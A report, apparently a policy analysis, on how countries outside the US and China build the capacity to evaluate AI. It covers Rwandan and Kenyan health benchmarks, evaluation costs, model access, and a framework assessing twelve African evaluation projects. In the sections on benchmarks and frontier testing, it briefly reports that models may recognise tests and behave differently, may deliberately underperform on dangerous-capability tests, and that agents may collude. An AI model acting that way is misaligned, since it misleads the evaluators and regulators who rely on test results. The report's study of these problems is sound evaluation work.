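# Building the capacity to evaluate AI outside the countries that develop frontier models

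## What evaluation is and where it is done

AI evaluation means testing AI models and systems to find out what they can do, how safely they behave and what effects they have. A health ministry needs evaluations before it lets nurses consult a chatbot, a regulator needs them before it can enforce a safety rule, and a developer needs them before it releases a new model. Most states now depend on AI that foreign companies built, and few can test it themselves. They have the most difficulty testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, nearly all of which come from companies in the United States and China.

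Testing an AI model takes more than good questions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists computing power, access to the model, test data, tools for running and scoring the tests, and the funding, agreements and institutions that keep all of this available over time. A country's evaluation capacity consists of these resources and the staff to use them.

### One evaluation from start to finish

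Rwanda relies on about 60,000 community health workers, who have only narrow medical training. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examined whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could answer these workers' questions as well as Rwandan nurses and doctors could. Models had already done well in American medical licensing exams, but an English-language exam for American doctors does not measure that. An evaluation therefore starts with the choice of question. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network), a group of government testing bodies, likewise advises evaluators in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to settle their purpose, and then define exactly what they want to measure,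 before they pick a test.

The team then had to create its own test items. In December 2024 it trained 101 health workers from four districts to describe typical patients and ask the questions they would want answered about them. The workers recorded 7,143 such cases in Kinyarwanda on a phone app. Six nurses checked the cases and rejected 1,534. Software transcribed the remaining 5,609 and translated them into English, and linguists checked every translation. The first 2,784 translations came from a Rwandan company's tool, and the linguists left only 586 of them unchanged. The other 2,825 came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the linguists left 2,711 of those unchanged. Senior nurses and general practitioners then answered 5,422 of the questions, for comparison with the models, at $3.80 to $5.43 an answer. The human answers alone therefore cost between $20,000 and $30,000.

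Adapting an existing test can also be slow. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026) describes how evaluators in India reworked a well-known English-language test for social bias, which covered race, religion and disability but not caste. Before they could run the first experiment, they had to go through the question templates by hand, hire annotators to check that each one made sense in India, translate the set into seven languages, have people verify the translations and devise new metrics.

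The Rwandan team sent its questions to four of the five models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one organisation's software send text to a model on another's machines and receive the reply. This is black-box access, meaning that the evaluator sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. The fifth model, Meditron-70B, is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and adapt them. Digital Umuganda, the Rwandan technology company in the team, ran it on two AI chips in Google's cloud.

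White-box access extends to a model's internal workings, which makes further kinds of test possible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the United Nations' 40-member expert body (the UN Panel), gives the example of a classifier that reads a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Anyone with the hardware and the skill can get white-box access to an open-weight model, but only the developer can grant it for a closed one. Black-box test results can depend on the provider. The International Network warns that different providers may serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities, so an evaluator has to record which provider it used and check its results against published ones.

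Running the test was cheap compared with the rest of the work. An answer cost an average of $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda. Kinyarwanda costs more because developers charge by the unit of text, and the models break Kinyarwanda into more units. At the English price, all 5,422 questions come to about $19 per model. Dias reports that access to closed models can cost thousands of dollars. Both figures can be right because the Rwandan team asked short questions, while other evaluations need long tasks and many repetitions.

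Scoring took far more labour. The team drew a random sample of 524 questions, and six senior doctors rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. Two doctors scored each answer separately, then discussed any gap of more than one point. If the gap remained, the team dropped the question, which left 506. The doctors earned $9.17 per assessment.

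Rutunda and colleagues tested whether the differences in score were larger than chance would produce. Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 out of 5 and GPT-4o averaged 4.48. All five models scored above the local clinicians, and general practitioners averaged 0.83 points lower than Gemini-2. Four of the models scored about 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda, and Meditron's output in that language was unusable. The scores need some care to interpret, because the doctors seemed to favour the models' long, structured answers over the clinicians' brief ones, and a single question and answer is much simpler than a consultation.

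The team published its results in February 2026 and put the scored sample online. It gave the full dataset to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, a government body, so that outside researchers who want it must show a fair return to the people who supplied the data. Holding test items back also has a technical advantage, because a model trained on the answers may score well from memory.

Fourteen months had passed since the first workshops, and developers had released new models. When the same group published a follow-up in July 2026, it was already using GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the test whenever the model changes, and keep checking even when it does not, because a model can answer the same question differently on another day. Doctors cannot do this at scale. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that even at a tenth of the doctors' fee, checking one answer per health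 worker per working day would cost Rwanda more than $13 million a year. The follow-up, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), tested AI models as scorers instead. Even the most expensive cost about one seventy-fifth as much as a doctor. But the best of the five matched the doctors on only four of the eleven criteria, and none flagged any demographic bias in roughly 3,000 answers, although the doctors found some.

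### Benchmarks and other kinds of test

The Rwandan question set is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models and repeat tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and the International Network expects them to be among the first tests that new evaluators run. However, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models once they all score close to full marks. Some models also now detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

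In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a system fail, for instance by getting around its safeguards. An audit is a structured, independent evaluation of a specific system that is in use or nearly so, and its findings are documented. An auditor of software that ranks welfare claims, for example, would examine the claims it handled and the decisions that followed, as well as the model inside it.

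None of these methods shows whether people end up better off. For that, researchers have to measure effects on people directly, ideally by giving the AI to some and not to others. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* and the study before it, doctors graded written answers. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar written test in Kenya with 507 local cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a Kenyan trial that followed patients. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 facilities to work with or without a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were somewhat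 lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit. This does not contradict the Rwandan benchmark, which tested a different task in a different country, but a ministry that had seen only benchmark scores could easily have expected a clearer benefit.

*Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for the next stage of the Rwandan work, describes one intermediate step. Health workers record real consultations, and a model proposes a diagnosis, a referral decision and a treatment plan from the transcript. Doctors then judge the model's proposals alongside the health worker's decisions. Patients receive their usual care throughout.

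### Three objects of assessment

"Evaluating AI" can mean assessing a frontier model, a deployed system, or the effects of AI on a whole economy or society. People often discuss these without distinguishing them, but a country may be able to assess one and not the others.

The pressing questions about a frontier model concern what it could do in anyone's hands, such as whether it would help a criminal break into a power company's network or ignore instructions while working on its own. Answering them takes specialised staff and often more access to the model than the public has. Such testing is the main work of AI safety institutes, which are state-backed technical bodies, some now known by other names. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay from around 2024 on the OECD's AI policy site, lists two other functions, basic research and information exchange, and notes that only government bodies authorised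 to handle sensitive information can run some tests bearing on national security.

A deployed system is a narrower and more local object of evaluation. It consists of a model and the instructions, software, staff and procedures around it. The model need not be a frontier model or even a language model. The Kenyan trial assessed a system of this kind. The hospital or ministry that uses the system holds much of the evidence, and an evaluator can learn a great deal from it without special help from the developer.

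Measuring AI's effects on an economy or society requires different evidence, such as employment records, surveys and school results. The UN Panel cites research that found employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish research that found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Access to the inside of a model would not explain the difference. A third country could not safely assume that either result applies to it, because labour laws, employers and schooling differ.

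### Where developers build AI and where people test it

The UN Panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and institutions elsewhere produced 13.

The computing figures come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, whose dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They believe the split between countries is broadly representative, but note that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, since many owners rent theirs out over the internet. The model counts come from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so the 13 models from other countries do not necessarily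 match the best American and Chinese ones. Stanford HAI adds that industry made more than 90% of the notable models and that the most capable are now the least transparent, with the developers of several no longer disclosing the training code, dataset size or training time.

According to the UN Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. The Panel also finds that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies focus disproportionately on large firms and formal jobs. This leaves a large gap in the evidence for places where most people work informally.

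AI evaluation is not necessarily concentrated in the countries where AI is built. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 used 200,000 chips, while Digital Umuganda needed two to run Meditron for its test. The United Kingdom has only a marginal place in the supercomputer figures, yet it led a 2025 international test of AI agents together with Singapore. Hosting developers also does not guarantee that a country can check their work. The UN Panel observes that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

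Evaluation tends to be done near the companies that build the models, for three specific reasons. Developers decide who gets deep access to closed models. Demanding tests use far more computing power than the Rwandan one did. Skilled people go where the industry is, and the UK's institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near them. Governments, funders and companies could change each of these arrangements, but people who want them to do so disagree about what is mainly missing. One view is that countries lack resources: computing power, model access, data, trained staff and money. Another is that they lack control, because evaluators outside the main centres supply data, languages and test questions while others set the rules and own the computing hardware. A third is that they lack paid demand, since hardly anyone is required to commission an audit and trained auditors need paid work.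 A fourth is that they lack a shared assessment, which countries would carry out together and whose findings all of them could use.

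## First view: the resources are missing

On the resource view, most states do not test AI because an evaluation needs several resources at once and they lack at least one. Chips are of little use to a ministry with nobody who can write a test, and the person who could write it will take another job if the ministry cannot pay. If this is right, supplying whatever is missing should lead states to evaluate AI. Dias interviewed 20 people who assess AI in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and many of them named the shortage of computing power as a major obstacle. The UN Panel likewise says that most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect because computing power, expertise and data are concentrated where companies build AI.

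The resources a country needs depend on the type of evaluation. A basic evaluation runs an existing benchmark on a publicly available model. A mid-level evaluation adapts or builds a test for a particular country and purpose, as the Rwandan team did, and repeats it when the models change. A frontier-level evaluation looks for dangerous abilities in the newest models, preferably before release. The requirements are roughly as follows.

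| Input | Basic | Middling | Frontier-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A laptop and a paid API, or one rented chip | A few chips for days or weeks | Large clusters, available at short notice |
| Model access | A public API or downloaded weights | The same, with stable versions and room to explore | Access before release, ideally to internal workings |
| Test data and tools | A public benchmark and free software | Local test items that local experts have checked | Secret test items and simulated environments |
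| Skilled staff | One or two people who know programming and statistics | The same, plus translators, lawyers and specialists in the field of use | Dozens of researchers, plus experts in fields such as hacking and chemistry |
| Premises | An ordinary office | Safe storage for personal data and unpublished test items | Isolated networks and rooms for classified work |
| Money | Tens to thousands of dollars in running costs | Tens of thousands of dollars a test, mostly in wages | $10 million a year and upwards for a standing institute |

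### Computing power, test material, people and premises

The cost of computing power rises with the number of models and questions. One large benchmarking exercise, Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), tested 30 models on 42 scenarios with 17.4 million queries. Dias reports that access to the closed models cost $38,001. The open models took an estimated 19,500 hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, which is more than two years on a single chip. Google Cloud rents out GPUs for about $500 to $64,000 a month, so a university group or a charity would struggle to repeat the exercise. A health ministry that wants to compare three chatbots on one task needs far less computing power.

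The price of computing power matters more to evaluators than its location. Only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI, according to Dias, and the owners of those centres may not let evaluators use them. Evaluators can rent chips abroad instead, but they have to pay in dollars and need a stable internet connection, which only 38% of Africans had in 2024. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations Development Programme figure that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power.

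Software is the easiest input to share. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away many of its evaluation tools, including Inspect, for researchers elsewhere to use and build on. Test data is harder to get. Dias describes how AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to assess AI safety without breaking Kenyan data protection law or neighbouring countries' rules that personal data must stay within their borders. AICE Africa resorted to federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on local devices, and to blockchain cryptography. Both are difficult and expensive, and Dias thinks that anonymising the data could have protected people equally well for much less money. Part of the shortage of test data is therefore a legal problem, which a parliament could ease without buying anything.

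Even the US government, which has its own AI testing centre, draws on private companies for testing material. In October 2026 the American company Scale published DualChem through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The benchmark is intended to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

People are scarcer than software almost everywhere. A technical evaluation needs people who know machine learning, programming, statistics and the field in which the system will be used, plus a lawyer if it has to show compliance with a law. Kore and Dhawan report in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that several institutes have struggled to hire and keep technical staff because frontier companies pay substantially more. Some have tried joint appointments with universities, sabbaticals from industry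 and rotating fellowships. Advanced economies are short of such staff too. Poorer countries face the same competition with fewer university courses to draw on, and Dias notes that many of the specialists they train emigrate. More money would not end the shortage quickly, because recruits need years of training and may then leave the country that paid for it.

Secure premises matter mainly at the frontier. A US executive order of June 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes using government-funded research centres as outside assessors, partly because they already have the secure facilities and technical staff for such work. A state without security-cleared staff and protected rooms could not easily receive a classified test, even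 from a friendly government. It could still run the Rwandan benchmark, which requires only secure storage for patients' data and for any questions the state wanted to keep from developers.

### What the British and American institutes have

The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. It can also give more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. The institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world in a job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). It has grown quickly from an early technical team that Kore and Dhawan put at just over 30. Its chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and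 its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The American counterpart is much smaller. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A bill before Congress would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need, according to Roll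 Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire. Even if the bill passes, Congress must still provide the money. As of November, it had not settled science funding for 2027, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026).

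CAISSI's difficulties go beyond its budget. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the centre has stopped publishing its research. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relays an October report by The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Some critics fear that political control could lead the centre to soften its findings. Others expect that closeness to the president would bring it more attention and perhaps more money.

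Dias puts initial government allocations for trust and safety at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with 2025 budgets of $51 million for the EU institute and $36.5 million for the Canadian one. Dias also gives $82 million for the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the $10 million reported by ABC News and Roll Call. The amount Congress appropriated is the better guide.

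By that figure, Brazil's allocation is not far below the American one, but Brazil clearly cannot test frontier models nearly as well. The US government can also draw on its intelligence agencies and contractors such as Scale, and most of the leading developers are within its jurisdiction. The resource view can explain this if it counts everything a country can draw on, but an institute's budget is then a poor measure of what its government can test.

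### Access that money does not buy

Most of the inputs can be bought, but deep access to a closed model depends on the developer's consent. Anyone with a credit card can usually send questions to a public API, which is enough for a basic evaluation. More exacting work requires greater access and independence. Adan and colleagues refer to AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, under which evaluators should at least be able to make open-ended queries and ideally see the model's internals. Evaluators should also have enough time and computing power to explore, and should themselves decide what to test and how to present the results. A developer can refuse or withdraw any of this. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

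Public access also comes late. Evaluators who must wait for a model's release can warn users but cannot influence whether the company releases it. Some models may never be generally released. The UN Panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, which the developers set themselves without outside checks. A country that relies on public APIs could be unable to test the models that cause the most concern.

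The British and American governments have obtained earlier access by asking for it. Kore and Dhawan recount that in 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak secured promises from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to let the UK examine their models before release. In its 2026 executive order, the US government asks developers to give it access to certain models voluntarily for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake in choosing those models, because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the text had still not been released, so other governments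 could not read the terms and ask for the same ones.

Developers also shape the tests themselves, and more chips or staff would not change that. The UN Panel observes that the companies under evaluation currently design most of the methods for evaluating safety. It contrasts AI with medicines and aircraft, which undergo standardised independent assessment, and concludes that assurance of AI's safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

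Open-weight models avoid this problem because the developer cannot revoke a downloaded copy. A new team can learn white-box methods on them at modest cost. But what it learns about one model may not hold for a closed model from another company, and the most capable models are mostly closed.

### Why frontier testing keeps getting harder

A benchmark can lose its value within months, partly because a model trained on its answers may still fail on similar questions it has not seen. Evaluators increasingly keep their test items private for this reason, but other teams then cannot reuse them and have to write more of their own. Testing a closed model through an API also sends the questions to machines run by the developer or its cloud provider, so the evaluator has to rely on a contract to govern what happens to them.

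Models also improve until a test can no longer distinguish between them. According to the UN Panel, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A replacement test must be harder, so fewer people can write it or check the answers.

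Some models can recognise that they are being tested, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weaker evidence that a model lacks them. The Panel warns that a model could underperform on such a test, either because someone instructed it to or of its own accord. An evaluator who sees a model fail to plan a cyberattack then has to work out whether it lacked the ability or held back. More realistic tests may help, and so may examining the model's internal activity while it answers, but realistic tests cost money and internal access to a closed model requires the developer's agreement.

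AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, add the largest expense. To find out what an agent would do inside a company, testers must build an imitation of the company, with files, accounts, working programs and a record of every action. The agent must be able to make real mistakes there without reaching real systems. The Panel reports that such environments cost more to build than a knowledge quiz and that few organisations have invested enough in them. Several agents working together can also coordinate badly, come into conflict or collude, which a test of one agent would not reveal.

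The tasks are also getting longer. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by how long people take to do them, doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, tasks set at the limit of the models' abilities would have to be three to eight times as long after a year. If evaluators pay programmers to attempt the tasks first, to find out how hard they are, the programmers would need correspondingly more time.

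### What one test costs

An evaluator who adds one new model to an existing test already has the questions. At the English price in the Rwandan study, the model's answers to the 524 sampled questions would cost less than $2.

Two doctors would then have to score each answer. At the study's fee of $9.17 per assessment, this would cost about $9,600, more than 5,000 times the cost of the answers. Even at a tenth of that fee, the doctors would cost about $960, still far more than the answers. These figures exclude the time needed to collect, translate and check the questions.

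Writing the questions is a fixed cost that evaluators can share, because the questions can be reused. The cost of scoring grows with each new model, because each one produces new answers. For ten models, computing would cost less than $20 and doctors' time about $96,000. An evaluator can avoid most of that cost by using multiple-choice questions, which software can mark, but a multiple-choice score is weaker evidence of how well a model would advise a health worker.

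Cheaper computing would therefore save this evaluator little. If running a model cost a tenth as much, the evaluator would save less than $2 on the sample and still owe the doctors $9,600. The same price cut would matter more for a large benchmark such as HELM, where API fees would fall from $38,001 to about $3,800.

Lower prices also help more with existing tests than with new ones. A ministry can spend less to rerun an old benchmark and check whether an inexpensive new model does as well as last year's best one. But to find out what the newest model can do, an evaluator must pay whatever its developer charges and run it on tasks hard enough to challenge it.

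Evaluators pay more to test models in low-resource languages, those with little machine-readable text or speech. Adan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Solatorio and colleagues, which documents higher financial costs and greater environmental impact per unit of useful output in these languages. Providers charge in US dollars, so exchange rates make the expense harder to predict. The difference hardly matters on a small test. In the Rwandan study, Kinyarwanda cost about a quarter more than English, which added roughly $5 to a full run. The same percentage increase would add nearly $10,000 to HELM's API fees. In most low-resource languages, labour is again the larger expense, since somebody has to write, translate and check the test.

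### Evaluations that needed little hardware

Several useful evaluations needed very little equipment, which is the main objection to the resource view. Adan and colleagues found that a study of AI for fetal ultrasound ran on a single consumer graphics card, and that a Ugandan study of speech recognition used about 20 GPU-hours. Even at the highest rental price Dias quotes, 20 hours would cost less than $1,800. If hardware were the only obstacle, many more institutions could already do this work. In the ultrasound case, Adan and colleagues conclude that the African hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

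The objection succeeds against anyone who equates resources with chips. It is weaker against the resource view as a whole, because expertise and institutional capacity are also resources, and a government can pay for both, though they take time to build. But having these resources does not guarantee authority. A hospital could have a trained team and its own computer and still have no say in a study that another institution designed.

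The two low-hardware cases also involved specialised systems for scans and speech, which are much smaller than frontier models, and neither required a simulated company or a secure room. They are good evidence about deployed systems of that kind but do little to show what it takes to test a frontier agent.

The resource view is least convincing for basic benchmarks of public models, since the software is free and a run can cost less than a day's wages. It is more convincing for tests of deployed systems and of local languages, if "resources" means mainly wages, training and data. The same is largely true of studies of AI's effects on jobs or schools, for which a government needs surveys, administrative records and statisticians far more than GPUs.

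The view holds best for frontier-level testing, where the shortages of computing power, specialists, secure premises and money are all real and expensive to fix. But a country that matched the British institute in all four resources would still need a developer's consent to examine a closed model before its release.

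## Second view: control is missing

The developer's consent is the most obvious thing an evaluator cannot buy, but people who hold the control view think there are several others. In any evaluation, somebody decides what counts as harm, which models to test, how to score the answers and whether to repeat the test next year. People outside the main centres often contribute translations, scans or test questions without having a say in these decisions. If this view is right, giving them more credits or chips on the same terms would let more of them take part but leave the decisions with the same institutions.

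Adan and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They distinguish a capacity gap, which more resources would close, from a control gap, which would last until the terms changed. Their opening example is Kenya's AI safety institute, which wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 joint testing exercise. No record shows that the institute ran a model or had the right to reuse the tasks afterwards.

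*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) presents a political version of this view. It argues that Africa's history gives the continent every reason to seek sovereignty over technology, meaning control of its own infrastructure. It reports concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the states measured, and calls for an African AI safety institute and benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. Two of its co-authors, Adan and Wiaterek, also wrote the later paper, so the two papers are not independent support for the view.

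### Power, access, adequacy and independence

Adan and colleagues call their framework PAAI, after the four dimensions on which they assess an evaluation.

In this view, power is control over the evaluation, and it takes two forms. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to test it and what counts as harm or success. An evaluator can hold it over the framework, by setting the harm categories, metrics and scoring rules, or only over the content, by adding tasks or languages under somebody else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation needs.

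Access means the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources: who is eligible, how long access lasts, whether it can be renewed, what the evaluator may publish, and whether the evaluator runs the models itself or only works on outputs others have produced. Adequacy means that the evaluation is good enough for its purpose, with enough model access, computing power and time, and that it suits the place whose risks it is meant to describe. Independence means that evaluators can choose their targets, test them aggressively, publish the results and continue when new models appear, without anyone's approval.

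A team can have one kind of power without the other. For example, it may be completely free to write its own questions but see only a model's replies. It then cannot run any test that requires the model's internal activity, however well designed the test is. The two kinds of power combine in four ways, which Adan and colleagues call configurations.

| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls the infrastructure |
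|---|---|---|
| **Others design the evaluation** | Extractive collaboration | Execution without design |
| **The evaluator designs it** | Dependent innovation | Constrained independence |

In an extractive collaboration, the local partner contributes labour, data or a limited part of the design to someone else's study. In dependent innovation, a team designs its own evaluation but cannot run or repeat it without resources that others control. In constrained independence, a team can both design and run evaluations, at least in part, and mainly lacks money or staff. In execution without design, a team runs tests that others wrote. Adan and colleagues found no African project in this last category, though the EU AI Office was in it during the joint exercise on AI agents.

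The classification separates situations that need different remedies. A grant would greatly help a team in constrained independence, but it would do much less for a hospital whose foreign partner makes all the decisions, unless the hospital could use the money to start its own study.

### The twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories for African AI evaluation projects between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidates, examined 47 closely and kept 12. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough public documentation to answer questions on at least two of the four dimensions. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

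The paper codes an evaluator as having infrastructure authority if it controlled the resources for the funded period and no provider could withdraw them at will. A charity's grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, while free credits from a cloud company give it only partial authority. The paper rates independence at four levels. "None" means that the evaluator has no documented control over targets, execution or publication. "Minimal" means that it contributes content but cannot run or continue the evaluation. "Partial" means that it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that others can withdraw. "High" means that it controls design, execution and publication, and is limited only by a lack of resources.

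| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Main resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extractive collaboration** | | | | |
| Multilingual joint test (Kenya's part) | External | External | Singapore's testing platform | None |
| Joint test of AI agents (Kenya's part) | Partial | External | Lead institute's platform | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google study of medical models | External | External | Published literature on African herbal remedies | Not assessed |
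| Barcelona fetal ultrasound study | External | External | African scans, a graphics card in Spain | Not assessed |
| **Dependent innovation** | | | | |
| Uhura, a science and truthfulness benchmark | African-led | External | Free credits from OpenAI | Partial |
| AfroBench, a benchmark of 64 languages | African-led | External | Credits from Google and OpenAI | Partial |
| IrokoBench, a benchmark of 17 languages | African-led | External | Five short-term grants and credits | Partial |
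| Kenyan critique of OpenAI's HealthBench | African-led | None used | Public documents | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan-led review of AI in universities | African-led | None used | Published studies | Of the analysis only |
| **Constrained independence** | | | | |
| Lelapa AI's language model InkubaLM | African-led | Partial | Free credits from Microsoft | Partial |
| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study | African-led | African-led | Charitable grant | High |
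| SAfriSenti, a collection of labelled tweets | African-led | African-led | University computers, paid cloud, volunteers | High |

Eight of the projects could be rated for independence. Two others ran no models, and the Georgia Tech and Barcelona studies had no African author with a design or analysis role to rate. Only the two projects with high independence were coded as African-led on both kinds of power. The study's main finding is that design authority alone never raised independence above partial.

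All twelve projects ran on resources with an end date. None of the access programmes they used renews automatically, so researchers have to apply again. IrokoBench had to combine five sources, each with its own application. None of the commercial providers publishes its rules on what researchers may publish.

### Sunbird AI, AfroBench and the Barcelona scans

Six researchers, all at the Ugandan research organisation Sunbird AI, studied how much recorded speech a team needs to build usable speech recognition in an African language. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech model, on between 1 and 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda and tested each on the same 1,000 recordings. The original model got 44% of words wrong. Training on 50 hours of speech cut the error rate to 12.5%,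 and training on all 1,400 hours cut it to 7.1%. The researchers also analysed the errors of a Kikuyu version and released their code and models.

Adan and colleagues say the computing came from a Hewlett Foundation grant and totaled about 20 GPU-hours, but that seems to be the length of the longest training run alone. Akera and colleagues list times that add up to about 86 hours for the Kinyarwanda training runs and 27 for the tests. That is less than five days on a single chip, so the study still needed little hardware. Because Whisper is open-weight, OpenAI could not have stopped the study. The recordings came from a competition run by Digital Umuganda, the Rwandan company that also took part in the health worker study.

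*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) combines 22 datasets covering 15 kinds of task. It comes from Masakhane, a pan-African community of language technology researchers, who ran 12 models on it. Access to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o cost about $2,500 each, and a hosting service for open models cost another $1,200. Google and OpenAI gave credits, and Microsoft and Canadian public bodies gave other funding. Even so, Ojo and colleagues say that costs limited which models they could include and how thoroughly they could test them. They made a smaller version of the benchmark, with seven datasets and 14 African languages, which they have since used to test newer models such as GPT-4.1.

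Even with credits, the AfroBench team could not tell whether a model had already seen the test material in training, because developers do not disclose exactly what they train on. A team that paid for its own access would have the same difficulty.

The label "African-led" also needs some care. Five of AfroBench's seven authors list Masakhane as an affiliation, but all seven also list a Canadian or British institution, and both contact addresses are at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Masakhane may well have set the agenda, but an African government that needed evaluators at short notice would find some of this group in Canada.

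The Barcelona study, *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings* (Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a model trained on European ultrasound scans would work in African hospitals with less advanced equipment. The model identifies which part of the fetus a scan shows. The researchers trained it on scans from 1,792 patients in Spain, checked it on 1,008 patients in Denmark, and then tried it on about 25 patients each from Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda. Results in the African countries were uneven until the researchers retrained the model's last four layers on local scans. It then scored above 98% in every country on a standard measure of how well a model separates categories, on which guessing scores 50%. Scans from four to six local patients were enough to reach the best performance.

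All of this ran on one consumer graphics card. The paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images and records no African role in the design, training or analysis. *Author Correction* (Sendra-Balcells et al., 2023) lists only European funders. The lack of expertise that Adan and colleagues cite can only partly explain this division of work, because the ten co-authors' affiliations include a medical image-processing centre at Nile University in Egypt. This case counts against the resource view, since a suitable computer was cheap and the African co-authors already had at least some of the relevant skill.

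It is less clear that "extractive" is the right word, because it suggests that one side took something without a fair return, and Adan and colleagues coded only who held authority. Sendra-Balcells and colleagues promised to publish the African scans openly, which would let researchers in Cairo or Kampala rerun the analysis on a similar graphics card. A hospital might reasonably contribute 25 patients' scans in exchange for evidence that a diagnostic tool works on its machines. Only the people involved could say whether the hospitals in this study wanted a larger role, and Adan and colleagues worked from documents.

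### Why dependence might distort an evaluation

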